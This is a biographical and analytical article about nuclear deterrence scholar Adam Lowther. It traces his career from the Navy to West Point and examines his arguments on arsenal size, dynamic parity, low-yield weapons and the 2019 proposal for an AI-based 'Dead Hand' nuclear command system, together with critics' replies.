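# Adam Lowther: his career in nuclear deterrence and his case for AI in nuclear command

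## Lowther's career from the Navy to West Point

Adam Lowther is an American political scientist who studies nuclear deterrence. He has spent most of his career teaching, editing and doing research for the US Air Force and Army, and is now a professor at the US Military Academy at West Point. Readers outside his field know him mainly for *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), which he and Curtis McGiffin, a retired Air Force colonel, published on the website War on the Rocks in August 2019. They argued that the United States may need a system based on artificial intelligence that could detect a nuclear attack, choose a response and direct it. Two weeks later, Field's *Strangelove redux* (2019), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, summed up the idea as giving AI "control over the launch button". In October, Lowther wrote in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control,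 and Communications* (2019) that he and McGiffin had not expected "such great and mostly critical interest".

Nuclear deterrence, Lowther's field, means preventing an attack by convincing an adversary that the harm from retaliation would outweigh any gain from the attack. In *What is Deterrence (Pt. 1)*, a National Institute for Deterrence Studies podcast episode, Lowther divides deterrence more broadly into dissuasion, denial and threat; the form at issue here is the threat of retaliation. The United States can deliver nuclear weapons by land-based missile, submarine and bomber, which together make up the triad. A second strike is nuclear retaliation after an enemy has attacked first with nuclear weapons. If an enemy thinks it could destroy the means of a second strike, the threat of retaliation no longer deters it.

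Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of sensors, links, procedures and people through which a president learns of an attack and orders nuclear forces to act. It matters to deterrence as much as the weapons do, because missiles that survive an attack are useless if nobody can order their launch. Lowther and McGiffin argue that an adversary must expect the United States to see a launch and answer it with a devastating response. Lowther, a scholar of deterrence, came to write about computers because deterrence depends on these systems.

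### Navy service and degrees

Most of the public record of Lowther's career consists of biographies published by employers and conference organizers. These share whole sentences, so they are not independent of one another. The fullest is *Dr. Adam Lowther*, a speaker biography from an event of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces. It is the only one with a dated list of his degrees and assignments.

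According to that list, Lowther served as a deck seaman on the destroyer USS *Ramage*, based in Norfolk, Virginia, from January 1995 to July 1997. He then did personnel work in Phoenix, Arizona, first for a year with a detachment of Naval Mobile Construction Battalion 17, a Seabee (naval construction) unit, and then with a naval communications unit until July 2002. The other biographies omit the communications unit but include a posting in London at the headquarters of US naval forces in Europe. STRATCOM mentions the London posting in its summary but not in its dated list, so the posting has no firm date.

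These were enlisted jobs, and they overlapped with his university studies. Lowther earned a bachelor's degree at Arizona State University in 1999, a master's there in 2001, and a doctorate at the University of Alabama in 2006. West Point's faculty page, *Adam Lowther*, says the bachelor's was in political science and the other two degrees were in international relations. The dated list of his jobs has none between July 2002 and June 2008.

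### The Air Force Research Institute

In June 2008 Lowther became a research professor at the Air Force Research Institute (AFRI), at Maxwell Air Force Base in Alabama. The Air Force had announced the institute a year earlier, under the name Air University Research Institute, as part of a reorganization of Air University, its center for professional education. *Air University reorganization yields new AF research group* (Harrison, 2007) describes a plan for the institute to take research questions from the Air Force chief of staff and other senior leaders, and to run Air University's journals and press. It would employ about twenty researchers, compared with four at a predecessor. The planners wanted it to resemble the Army's Strategic Studies Institute.

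The Air Force Research Institute (AFRI) was an in-house think tank. According to his biographies, Lowther led and took part in studies that the chief of staff directed. AFRI also worked on non-nuclear subjects. It spent a year on a study of the Asia-Pacific that included an international conference, and Lowther edited the proceedings, *The Asia-Pacific Century*. A review in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, a journal that also belonged to AFRI, describes thirteen chapters by thirteen civilian scholars, two of them from the region, on how the strategic situation there might look in twenty years.

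From June 2014 to October 2015 Lowther directed AFRI's Center for Academic and Professional Journals, which published *Strategic Studies Quarterly* and *Air and Space Power Journal*. The quarterly is a forum on strategy and defense policy for officers, officials and academics. *Air and Space Power Journal* covers air, space and cyberspace power, and it had the larger reach. GovEvents' *Air Force Research Institute*, a profile signed by the institute's director at the time, claims that the journal had more than 800,000 hits a month, 13,000 online subscriptions and editions in six languages. Some of these connections lasted. Lowther and McGiffin's 2019 article closes with thanks to Mike Guillot, the quarterly's editor.

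### The deterrence school at Kirtland

Lowther was the founding director of the School of Advanced Nuclear Deterrence Studies (SANDS) at Kirtland Air Force Base in New Mexico. STRATCOM lists his tenure as October 2015 to October 2018, but he seems to have started slightly earlier. In an Air Force news release, *Kirtland hosts new AFGSC nuclear deterrence studies school*, Thomas (2015) already called him the director on August 3, 2015, a week before classes began.

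The school came out of a bad decade for the Air Force's nuclear forces. In 2007 a bomber crew unknowingly flew six nuclear cruise missiles from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. Mauroni (2026) recalls in *There's No Fighting in the War Room* that a long study followed, along with worry that the Air Force had lost its understanding of deterrence, and that in 2009 the service created Air Force Global Strike Command, which put the long-range missiles and the bombers back under one commander.

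The worry about education came from an official task force led by James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary. It reported in two parts in 2008, which Everstine (2016) summarized in *Air Force Magazine*. In the first part, the task force found that after the Cold War the Air Force had cut nuclear training and education "to the point of near elimination". In the second, which covered the whole Defense Department, it found that many senior military and civilian leaders lacked the background to understand deterrence, including its psychology and politics. It called for a review of what the service academies and staff colleges taught. In 2014, investigators implicated dozens of missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana in a cheating scandal. The Air Force then sent teams to interview airmen of every rank, and part of that review called for more professional education in nuclear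 careers.

During the review, General Stephen Wilson, who led Global Strike Command, heard about a 13-month master's program the Air Force's transport command ran for selected officers, and he wanted one like it. Work began in January 2015, commanders picked the first students by May, and they arrived in August. Lowther, who worked on the curriculum with instructors from the Air Force Institute of Technology, told Everstine that this was "incredibly fast" for the federal bureaucracy. He said the school was meant to restore knowledge the Air Force had lost since it disbanded Strategic Air Command, its Cold War bomber and missile force.

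Students spent a year on a master's degree in operations management. About two-thirds of the classes were on that subject, and the rest were on weapons effects, policy and history. Students also worked through a reading program of "great books" on deterrence, wrote a thesis on a question useful to the command, and made about twenty trips to the nuclear weapons laboratories, missile and bomber bases, Strategic Command, and allies in Europe and Asia. One student told Thomas, in *SANDS graduates first class, new generation of deterrence experts*, that the class covered ten weeks of material on each subject in two weeks.

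Six officers graduated on September 7, 2016. The second class had ten students, including a Navy submarine officer and a British defense ministry civilian. The command placed graduates in planning jobs at the Pentagon, Strategic Command or elsewhere. The program addressed Schlesinger's complaint that officers no longer understood what nuclear weapons were for. It had much less to do with the mistake in handling weapons and the poor supervision of missile crews that had caused alarm.

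While he ran the school, Lowther was also a non-resident senior fellow at the Mitchell Institute, an airpower think tank, according to his Defense One author page, *Adam B. Lowther*. In 2018 the Air Force made SANDS part of its Air Command and Staff College at Maxwell. There it became a ten-month graduate program on the theory and history of deterrence, according to *The School of Advanced Nuclear Deterrence Studies* (Hasenauer and Webb, 2019).

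### Louisiana Tech and the Army schools

Lowther was director of research and education at the Louisiana Tech Research Institute, according to the author's note under the August 2019 article. He taught courses there for the Air Force on deterrence strategy, the history of NC3 and the assessment of incoming attacks. McGiffin was at one time the institute's executive director and designed a catalog of NC3 courses for Global Strike Command's workforce, according to a biography attached to a later talk by the two men, SMA's *Dynamic Parity* (2024). Lowther later said the 2019 article came partly from his teaching there.

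Nearly every other account of Lowther's career omits Louisiana Tech. STRATCOM's biography skips from his Kirtland job, which ended in October 2018, to an Army school in August 2019. West Point's page and the biographies from his employers in between also leave it out. The post was evidently short, but Lowther held it when he made his best-known argument, and he was then teaching nuclear command systems to the people who worked on them. The article carried a notice that its views did not represent the Defense Department or either author's university.

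By October 2019 Lowther was professor of political science at the School of Advanced Military Studies (SAMS) at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, which trains Army officers in planning and strategy. There he taught lieutenant colonels and colonels a course on twenty-first-century conflict. He next directed the department of multi-domain operations at the Army Management Staff College, which educates the Army's civilian employees. "Multi-domain operations" is the Army's term for fighting on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace as a single campaign. Army University's *Dr. Adam Lowther* gives his title but no dates, and SMA adds that he built courses on the subject with a faculty of engineers and scientists. STRATCOM's opening lines place him at the staff college, but its list of assignments still shows SAMS as his current post. A shorter biography, *Dr. Adam Lowther* (2024), from the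 Joint Air Power Competence Centre, a NATO-affiliated center in Germany, omits both the staff college and Louisiana Tech.

### Strategic Command's research institute and NIDS

In September 2022 the University of Nebraska's National Strategic Research Institute (NSRI) announced that Lowther had joined as director of strategic deterrence research programs. NSRI has done research for Strategic Command under a standing arrangement since 2012. It is one of fourteen university centers with this kind of arrangement with the Defense Department, and in 2022 it was the only one sponsored by a combatant command. In *NSRI opens new research office at USSTRATCOM invests in strategic deterrence expertise* (2022), the institute described its role as finding out what the command needs and putting university researchers to work on it. Lowther worked regularly from NSRI's new office inside Strategic Command's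 headquarters near Omaha.

By then he had also helped found the National Institute for Deterrence Studies (NIDS), a nonprofit outside government that was incorporated in Delaware on June 27, 2022. According to the institute's history of itself in Global Security Review, Gerald Goodfellow, a retired brigadier general, came up with the idea in consultation with McGiffin, after the two had considered the future of the American arsenal and how little the public knew about its value in keeping the peace. The founding officers were James Petrosky as president, McGiffin as vice president for education, Lowther as vice president for research and William Murphy as strategic adviser. The biographies list NSRI and NIDS one after the other, but by these dates the two roles overlapped at first. None of the biographies gives the month when NIDS became his main job, but he had made the change by October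 2024, when he and McGiffin gave the talk that SMA recorded on dynamic parity, their proposal that US nuclear capability should match that of its adversaries.

NIDS calls itself a think tank and offers education, analysis and policy proposals, but it also describes its work as advocating peace through "America's vibrant nuclear deterrent". It runs a teaching arm, the NIDS Academy, and a series of seminars, and it counts more than sixty contributing experts and analysts. Lowther has co-hosted its weekly podcast, *The NIDS View*, and hosted another, *Nuclecast*, according to his author page at The National Interest, *Adam Lowther*.

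The institute's journal, Global Security Review, dates its origin to 2017, five years before NIDS was founded, so the institute presumably took over an existing title. The institute's account of itself names no donors and gives no budget. It does include an appeal for readers' donations, which says that money set aside for the journal since 2023 had gone to other priorities and that the journal would have to publish less. The appeal also promises "unbiased reporting", which is a lot for an advocacy group's journal to promise. The journal was still publishing new articles in late October and early November 2026.

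### West Point

By August 2026 West Point listed Lowther on its faculty. The page's heading gives his title as "Professor of History", but the text below lists him as professor of strategic studies, with a place in both the Department of History and War Studies and the Army Cyber Institute, the academy's research center on conflict in cyberspace. West Point gives no starting date, but it describes the vice presidency at NIDS as his previous position, which is the best evidence that he has left that post. The undated page at The National Interest still listed him as vice president for research when last saved. Global Security Review's *Adam Lowther, PhD* did too in June 2026, and also listed him as the journal's editor.

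## Deterrence and the size of the arsenal in Lowther's books and essays

Lowther's basic position on nuclear weapons has stayed the same throughout these jobs. He holds that the fear of nuclear retaliation has kept the great powers from fighting one another, and that the United States must pay for a force large and modern enough to maintain that fear. In an essay on the options that the strategist Bernard Brodie laid out in 1946, Trexel and Lowther conclude that deterrence is still the best way to prevent a great-power war, even with a much stronger China and a nuclear-armed North Korea. Lowther and his critics disagree mostly about how many weapons deterrence requires, and what kind.

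### The edited volumes

Lowther was the sole editor of two collections published while he worked at the Air Force Research Institute. *Deterrence* (Palgrave Macmillan, 2012) examines whether the Cold War idea is still useful in space, in cyberspace and against terrorists, which many scholars doubted at the time. Its contributors included Elbridge Colby, then at the Center for Naval Analyses, Gary Schaub Jr. of the University of Copenhagen, and Kevin Beeker of US Cyber Command. Lowther wrote the opening chapter, "How Has Deterrence Evolved?", and the section that follows it is on cyberspace. Extending deterrence this far is difficult because retaliation requires knowing who attacked and having something of theirs to strike, and with a hacker or a terrorist group both may be missing.

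The Air Force's Air University Press published the second collection, *Thinking about Deterrence*, in 2013. Its subtitle refers to "enduring questions" about rising powers, rogue regimes and terrorism, the same subjects as the first book.

Lowther moved from asking questions to open advocacy with *Defending the Arsenal* (2017), which he edited with Stephen Cimbala, a political scientist at Penn State Brandywine. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had led many people to wonder whether the triad still deterred anyone the United States was likely to fight. The book's abstract sets out an "unashamed pro-nuclear modernization position" and calls for new warheads, submarines, bombers and land-based missiles. It also opposes further cuts in the arsenal and "signing" the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which the United States signed in 1996 but has not ratified. One contributor, Robert Hoskins, argued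 that nuclear weapons save lives. Lowther's own chapter, written with Michaela Dodge, covers nuclear budgeting and, in the words of its subtitle, "the perilous impact of uncertainty".

The Louisiana Tech Research Institute published the *Guide to Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of Great-Power Competition* in October 2020, after Lowther had left for the Army. Matthew Kroenig, a deputy director at the Atlantic Council's Scowcroft Center, wrote two of its chapters, one on Iran and one titled "Nuclear Superiority Matters", according to the Atlantic Council's *Kroenig in Louisiana Tech Research Institute on US nuclear strategy* (2020). The second chapter is relevant to Lowther's later work because he now relies on Kroenig for the claim that the size of each side's arsenal helps decide who backs down in a crisis.

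### The 2010 argument about an Iranian bomb

On February 9, 2010, the *New York Times* published Lowther's essay "Iran's Two-Edged Bomb", which gave five ways an Iranian nuclear weapon might benefit the United States. The first, as quoted in the hostile reply *How Adam Lowther learned to stop worrying and love the (Iranian) bomb* (2010), was a chance "to finally defeat violent Sunni-Arab terrorist groups like Al Qaeda". Lowther reasoned that a nuclear Iran would threaten Saudi Arabia and the other Gulf states, and that the United States could offer to protect them. That offer would presumably give the United States something to bargain with.

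*Lowther's linkages* (2010) argued that he should have stopped at a narrower point, that a nuclear Iran would be less dangerous than most people supposed, because the rest of his case depended on too many governments behaving as Washington hoped. *The Dangers of A Nuclear Iran*, in *Foreign Affairs*, raised a more damaging objection. According to its summary, nobody could be sure how Iran would weigh the risks of brinkmanship, so it might be hard to deter from attacking American partners. If that is right, Lowther's plan fails at the first step, because a promise of protection would do little to stop an attack.

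He has since written about Iran differently. In 2024 he and McGiffin named it among the adversaries whose combined capabilities the United States should match, though Iran had no nuclear weapons and they did not mention it in their list of the strategy's purposes.

### Replacing the land-based missiles

The Air Force plans to replace its Minuteman III intercontinental missiles, which sit in underground silos, with a new missile called Sentinel. Lowther has long favored replacing all three parts of the triad, and two points he made in an October 2024 talk apply well to silo-based missiles. According to SMA, he said that adversaries understand symmetrical forces more easily, and that the United States needs systems it can build in quantity, so that it can replace any that fail or that an enemy destroys. Russia and China both keep most of their strategic warheads on land-based missiles.

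An attacker also gains less by striking silos than by striking parked bombers. Joe Buff, a senior fellow at NIDS, writes in *Strategic Sufficiency Is Not Enough* that planners often assign two or more warheads to a single silo. An attacker would then use at least two warheads to destroy a missile that might carry only one. In another of Buff's examples, one missile destroys eight parked bombers carrying twelve weapons each, or 96 weapons in total.

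The objection is mostly about money. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, report that Sentinel will enter service at least four years late and cost about 81 percent more than first planned. They add that before approving Sentinel, officials dismissed other options that looked workable and potentially far cheaper. Because of the delay, the Air Force will keep Minuteman III until at least 2050 instead of retiring it in the mid-2030s as planned. The missile can evidently last longer than the case for urgent replacement implied.

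Supporters of the triad answer that giving up missiles would save little. The National Interest's *The American Nuclear Arsenal Guarantees Peace* puts the saving from a submarine-only force at about $6.5 billion a year, out of $57 billion for a fully modernized triad. That estimate draws on a 2017 study done before Sentinel's costs rose, so the saving is probably larger now.

Lowther also weakened his own case in 2026, when he and Cimbala wrote in *Nuclear Strategic Parity in a Tripolar World* that the exact mix of strategic forces matters less than their overall size. If so, more warheads on submarines might work as well as new missiles in silos.

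### Low-yield weapons and the threshold for nuclear use

Most low-yield weapons, meaning those with less explosive power, are for use on or near a battlefield, and strategists call them tactical, theater or non-strategic weapons. Russia has far more non-strategic weapons than the United States. In *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) estimate that Russia has 1,794, all in storage, while the United States keeps about 100 bombs at bases in Europe.

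Lowther and Cimbala think this imbalance invites attack. In one of their scenarios, Russia uses very small nuclear weapons in Ukraine, China blockades Taiwan, and the two then strike American forces overseas but not the American homeland. The president could respond with conventional weapons and look weak, or launch a strategic nuclear war. The president could also take a middle course and use bombs from Europe or a low-yield warhead on a submarine missile, but Lowther and Cimbala argue that the United States has too few such options to match each step its enemies take. They want more nuclear weapons and aircraft in Europe, the return of American nuclear weapons to South Korea, and nuclear forces on alert in both regions.

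The argument that low-yield weapons *raise* the threshold for nuclear use is that an enemy who expects a response in kind has less reason to fire first. Amato (2026) makes the case more directly in *Not Imaginary*. He ran nuclear deterrence policy at the Pentagon for twelve years, and his team drafted the 2018 policy review that called for two new low-yield weapons. He was replying to Jay Tilden's argument, earlier in 2026, that officials were inventing a gap, since the United States already had enough ways to deter or answer a limited strike. Amato objects that Tilden was not present for the discussions that led to the recommendation. This objection is relevant to how officials reached their view, but not to whether they were right.

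Donlevy (2026), in *New Tactical Nuclear Weapons are a Strategic Blunder*, argues the reverse, that such weapons lower the threshold for nuclear use. A leader who believes that a small nuclear strike can stay small is more likely to order one, and nobody knows whether it would. Donlevy, who writes for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, was responding to a Senate Armed Services Committee defense bill that would let the Pentagon develop two more theater-range weapons, in addition to a nuclear cruise missile already under way.

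Amato is concerned with what an adversary would dare to do, while Donlevy is concerned with what any leader who has such weapons, including an American president, might be tempted to do. New weapons could affect both, and no limited nuclear war has ever taken place to show which effect is larger. Lowther and Cimbala's scenario doesn't settle the question either, because the president in it already has two kinds of low-yield weapon, and they concede that the existing arsenal may be enough to prevent the attack.

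### Dynamic parity

In a webinar on August 23, 2024, Lowther and McGiffin presented dynamic parity as a nuclear strategy for the next administration. The United States would keep a nuclear force roughly equal in size and capability to the combined forces of Russia, China and North Korea, and would expand or reduce it as theirs grew or shrank. They intend the strategy to avoid inferiority, reassure allies, manage the number of deployed weapons when no treaty does so, and guide decisions about the force's size and make-up.

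They built on the 2023 report of a commission that Congress had set up to study the country's strategic posture. Each party had appointed half of the members, and all of them signed the report. The commission called for a possible expansion of the arsenal but gave no numbers. Dynamic parity provides a rule for calculating them.

In the webinar, Lowther contrasted his rule with "strategic sufficiency", which means having just enough warheads to destroy the other side's missiles and bombers in a first strike. He said that if China deployed 300 missiles with eight warheads each, sufficiency might require 50 American missiles, while parity would require about 300. Buff adds that sufficiency fails if some weapons malfunction, if the targets move, or if the United States waits to be attacked, as it probably would.

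These are fair criticisms of a force built to strike first, but opponents of a larger arsenal need not want such a force. Some would keep the present number of weapons but aim fewer at enemy forces (counterforce targeting) and more at what the enemy's leaders value, such as cities or industry (countervalue targeting). Much of the argument over numbers depends on this choice. Counterforce targeting requires the American arsenal to grow as China builds silos, because each new silo is another target, while the number needed for countervalue targeting depends on how many American weapons would survive an attack.

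The size of the arsenal also depends on what one counts. The table gives estimates by Kristensen and colleagues for the beginning of 2026. The military stockpile includes warheads in storage but not retired ones.

| | Russia | China | North Korea | Combined | United States | US shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military stockpile | 4,400 | 620 | 60 | 5,080 | 3,700 | 1,380 |
| Deployed strategic warheads | 1,796 | 34 | 0 | 1,830 | 1,670 | 160 |

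To meet the rule, the United States would need 37 percent more warheads if the whole stockpile is counted, or about 10 percent more if only deployed strategic warheads are. For the smaller increase, it has 1,930 undeployed warheads to draw on. McGiffin and Lowther write of managing "operationally deployed" weapons, which suggests the smaller figure, but they also want to match overall capability, which suggests something nearer the larger one. The rule also leaves out Britain and France, nuclear-armed U.S. allies whose combined stockpile of 515 warheads would cover more than a third of the larger gap.

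Military advisers had already questioned this way of counting. In INSS's *Power Under Parity* (2019), experts considering parity with Russia and China across all kinds of military power rejected mathematical definitions of it and preferred to measure effectiveness region by region. Lowther and Cimbala come close to the same view when they write that Russia and China do not seem to be building forces able to disarm the United States, and mainly want to coerce it in their own regions. That supports adding theater weapons much more strongly than it supports matching both countries' strategic arsenals warhead for warhead.

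Adding the arsenals together also assumes that Russia and China would act together. Lowther and Cimbala admit that nobody outside the two governments knows how much they coordinate their nuclear planning, and call this one of the most important questions to answer.

### Whether matching two rivals would start an arms race

Suppose Russia insists on equality with the United States. To match Russia and China together, the United States needs 620 more warheads than Russia, before counting North Korea. Russia builds 620 to catch up, so the United States must build another 620, and so on. The two countries cannot both get what they want while China has any warheads. If China also insisted on equality with the United States, the American target would double in each round.

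The race would depend on whether the rivals follow such rules. China has not followed them so far, since it has about a sixth as many warheads as the United States. Lowther and Cimbala expect it to equal or pass the American total within the next decade if official estimates are right, but Kristensen and Korda expect its stockpile to stay much smaller than the American or Russian one. Russia is more likely to compete, but it has trouble building new missiles. Its Sarmat missile is more than eight years late and has failed in most of its test launches.

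Russia could still expand its deployed arsenal quickly at first. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) estimates that Russia could raise its deployed arsenal by up to 60 percent by loading stored warheads, and could arm its bombers within hours or days. Kristensen and colleagues count about 810 strategic warheads in reserve, which would allow a rise closer to 45 percent. The same article links worry about Russian nuclear strategy to decisions in France, Britain and the United States to enlarge their arsenals. Nuclear states therefore do react to one another, though not by a fixed formula.

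Lowther and Cimbala accept that critics may foresee an arms race, but argue that it would be "far less detrimental to American interests than nuclear inferiority". They suggest reducing the risk by explaining the strategy openly and by deploying weapons that can reach only Russia or only China. A short-range weapon in South Korea might reassure Moscow, but it would do nothing to reassure Beijing.

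The 2024 plan by McGiffin and Lowther called for loading three warheads on each Minuteman III and putting bombers on alert. Lowther and Cimbala reject both steps as a distraction for an Air Force already struggling to deliver new weapons on time. Their position rules out the quickest and probably cheapest way to increase the deployed force, so parity would depend more on new production.

Lowther and Cimbala say that no credible estimate exists for the cost of parity. They put the existing force and its planned replacements at about $81 billion a year, or "less than 10 percent" of the defense budget. Buff wrote that raising nuclear spending from 5 percent of the defense budget to between 8 and 10 percent would pay for the arsenal needed. An article in Global Security Review proposes a dedicated national fund so that budget fights in Congress do not delay the work. Tying American purchases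 to rivals' decisions would also let a rival drive up American costs by building more weapons or appearing to do so.

In October 2026, Giltner warned in *No, the US Doesn't Need More Nuclear Weapons* (2026) that President Trump's "about-face" on nuclear weapons would bring graver risks. In November, Trump met Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen and raised the prospect of cutting arsenals, according to Open Magazine's *'A nuclear war cannot be won'* (2026). The text of their agreement, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), promises talks on reducing nuclear risks but sets no limits on weapons. Under dynamic parity, the United States would cut its arsenal only after Russia or China cut theirs.

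## Attack-time compression: the problem Lowther and McGiffin described in 2019

In October 2019 Lowther wrote that designing courses for the Air Force NC3 Center had left him and McGiffin worried about how little time a president would have to assess an attack, go through the options and order a response. They distinguished the command network's "thick line", the full set of communications available in peacetime, from its "thin line", the smaller part meant to survive an attack. Lowther feared that both could fail before the president had responded.

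McGiffin had worked on the thin line himself. According to his official Air Force Institute of Technology biography, *Curtis D. McGiffin*, he was a navigator on the EC-135 "Looking Glass" in the 1990s and on the E-4B in the early 2000s. Commanders could direct nuclear forces from these aircraft if an attack destroyed their headquarters on the ground. In 2013 and 2014 he ran the Joint Staff's division for national and nuclear command, control and communications. He then taught at the National War College, where he developed its first elective on deterrence theory. When the article appeared, he was an associate dean at the institute.

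Lowther and McGiffin divide a nuclear response into three steps: *detect* (see a launch and establish that it is a real attack), *decide* (choose a response), and *direct* (send the order to the forces). "Attack-time compression" is their term for the shrinking time leaders have to complete all three before the weapons land. In the 1950s, Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the United States. Land-based missiles cut that to about 30 minutes, and submarine-launched missiles to about 15. Lowther and McGiffin quote Rich Moore, a RAND engineer, who estimated that a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies under power at about five times the speed of sound, would take perhaps six minutes from launch to impact.

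Later in the article they write that a president may have at most six minutes to make a decision. Moore's figure covers the missile's whole flight, and the president would get only part of that time. Ronald Reagan had already complained in his memoir of having six minutes to respond to "a blip on a radar scope", a passage Knight-Boyle (2025) quotes in *All the King's Weapons*.

### One attack, minute by minute

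Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a report for the Federation of American Scientists, describes how the American system would work in a first strike. In his scenario, diplomacy between Russia and NATO has collapsed, Russia is dispersing its mobile missiles, hackers have entered NATO's command networks, and American satellites are picking up ambiguous heat signatures. Hays gives the order of events but not the time each would take, only an overall warning of 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack, so the detailed timings here come from other sources. Suppose Russia now launches many land-based missiles that will land half an hour later.

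Satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines almost at once. Ground stations pass the data to Strategic Command, the Pentagon's command center and NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command. Within a few minutes, warning teams report how confident they are that the attack is real, and officers open an emergency conference. If the attack looks massive, they bring in the president immediately.

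About ten minutes after launch, ground radars could confirm what the satellites had detected. Commanders want two independent kinds of sensor because the system has raised false alarms. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress requested, describes two of them. In 1979 human error put a simulated Soviet attack into the warning system, and in 1980 a faulty computer chip made the system display a false attack. Officers recognized both as false before either reached the point of a presidential decision.

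The president, perhaps already in a bunker or an aircraft, hears the options and chooses one or decides to wait. If he chooses to strike, he confirms his identity with a code, and the Pentagon's command center encrypts and sends the order, which takes about a minute. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command whom the Congressional Research Service (2024) cites, estimated that land-based missiles would then fire in two minutes and submarines in 15, and nobody can recall a missile once it has been fired.

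The missiles in silos therefore need about three minutes from decision to launch. To launch them before impact at minute 30, the president would have to decide by minute 27, which is 17 minutes after the radars confirm the attack. Experts expect the president to have much less time. Knight-Boyle reports estimates of less than ten minutes from the moment the president hears of the attack. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two or three minutes at best, because so much of the half hour is spent establishing that the attack is real.

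By the same subtraction, a submarine-launched missile with a 15-minute flight leaves 12 minutes for detecting and deciding, and a cruise missile with a six-minute flight leaves three. At five times the speed of sound, the cruise missile would cover roughly 340 miles in six minutes, so it would have to come from a ship, submarine or aircraft fairly near the coast. It could hit Washington but not the missile silos in Montana, Wyoming and North Dakota. The danger is that it could kill the president or cut communications before anyone had ordered a response.

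### The argument and the new missiles

Lowther and McGiffin's argument has four premises:

1. New Russian and Chinese weapons are reducing the warning time.
2. The NC3 system may not be able to detect, decide and direct in the time that remains.
3. An adversary who sees this has less reason to fear retaliation and is therefore less deterred.
4. The planned modernization replaces old equipment without solving the problem.

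Most of Lowther and McGiffin's evidence about warning time concerns Russian weapons. One is Avangard, a glide vehicle that an intercontinental missile carries up and releases. It then glides at close to 20 times the speed of sound and can change course. They stress that the target of such a vehicle can remain unknown until the last seconds of flight.

In *Whither Skynet?*, a rebuttal published in War on the Rocks that September, O'Brien (2019) answered that a glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary ballistic missile over a long distance and would therefore give leaders more time. The president might not know where the warheads would land but would probably know how many were coming, and bombers would have longer to take off. Lowther's reply in October did not address the point about speed. However, glide vehicles do make an attack harder to interpret. Knight-Boyle notes that warning teams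 probably could not predict the vehicles' targets, and that a leader in a crisis might then assume the worst.

O'Brien, an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, considers cruise missiles a real but old danger. They fly low, give off little heat at launch and can approach by roundabout routes, so a submarine off the coast could strike Washington with little warning. Dozens of Soviet submarines could have done the same during the Cold War, and the United States prepared by dispersing its leaders among several fixed and mobile sites. O'Brien is more dismissive of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that Lowther and McGiffin also list, because it could not reach Strategic Command's inland headquarters in Nebraska.

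O'Brien is right that little of this is new, but the weakness can still be serious. Chambers and colleagues, writing two months before Lowther and McGiffin, named an attack on the national leadership as the most worrisome threat to decision time. Hays describes a more recent gap. The United States has closed its south-facing warning radars in Texas and Georgia, and in 2021 China tested a system that puts a glide vehicle into partial orbit, so it could approach from the south. A weapon on that path might avoid the radars that would otherwise confirm a satellite's warning.

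### Whether the response must come before impact

This arithmetic assumes that the president has to respond before the warheads land, but that deadline applies only to weapons that the attack would destroy. Submarines on patrol are very hard to find, and bombers can move if they have enough warning, so the deadline applies mainly to missiles in silos.

Chambers and colleagues examined this case after interviewing 33 specialists and running a workshop and two tabletop exercises. They judged it the most dangerous but least likely situation in which a president might need to launch quickly. If an enemy attacked only a few silos, the United States would still have hundreds of missiles and little reason to hurry. Only a massive strike that seemed likely to succeed would create strong pressure to launch. Several administrations have had a policy of not relying on the ability to launch before impact.

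Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, made a similar point when he told Field in August 2019 that a country with a secure second strike can "absorb some of these variations in speed" because it can always retaliate. Lowther and McGiffin's answer, as Field reports it, is that a second strike means a first strike has already happened somewhere. That is true, but launching sooner would not stop the warheads already in flight or save the places they are aimed at. It would get American missiles out of their silos before they were hit, and it might destroy some enemy weapons not yet fired.

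Lowther and McGiffin's better answer is the thin line, because a submarine that survives still needs an order to launch. Hays calls submarines the most survivable part of the triad but says that communicating with them in combat is a persistent problem. They stay submerged and depend on very low-frequency signals, some of which come from aircraft trailing long antennas. If the president and the successors were dead, or the communication links were down, the second strike that Horowitz considers secure would be much less so.

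Chambers and colleagues wrote that a president who thought the NC3 system was fragile might feel pressure to order a strike before it broke down, particularly if the president did not expect to survive. They recommended making both the weapons and the command system more survivable. Their argument supports Lowther's worry about fragility, but it implies that the remedy is a network that lasts longer, so that nobody has to decide in minutes.

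O'Brien suggested several measures he considered affordable: mobile command posts, duplicate infrastructure, and restoring in-flight refueling to the next Air Force One so that the president could stay in the air longer. American submarines could also carry a "letter of last resort", like the one on British submarines, which contains the prime minister's instructions in case all communications are lost. According to Hays, there is no public evidence that American submarines have anything similar.

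### What an adversary would conclude

Deterrence depends on what an adversary believes, and Lowther and McGiffin argue that shorter decision time is changing how Russia and China weigh the risks and rewards of an attack. They base this on the weapons those countries are building and on Russia's record of surprising the United States, as it did in Crimea. They offer no direct evidence of what Russian or Chinese leaders think about American command systems.

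O'Brien concluded instead that the same weapons protect Russia's ability to retaliate. Vladimir Putin had said they were meant to get past American missile defenses. Russia has long feared that those defenses, combined with American precision weapons, would let the United States strike first and then block Russia's retaliation. Putin's statement doesn't settle the matter, since he would hardly have announced a plan for a surprise attack, but O'Brien's explanation accounts for the weapons at least as well as Lowther and McGiffin's does.

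An attacker would also need to be confident of success. Chambers and colleagues considered Russia the only country with enough weapons to attempt a disarming strike. They thought the strike would almost certainly fail to destroy most of the American force unless Russia became far better at tracking submarines. Russia could attack the command system instead, but then its survival would depend on every backup failing.

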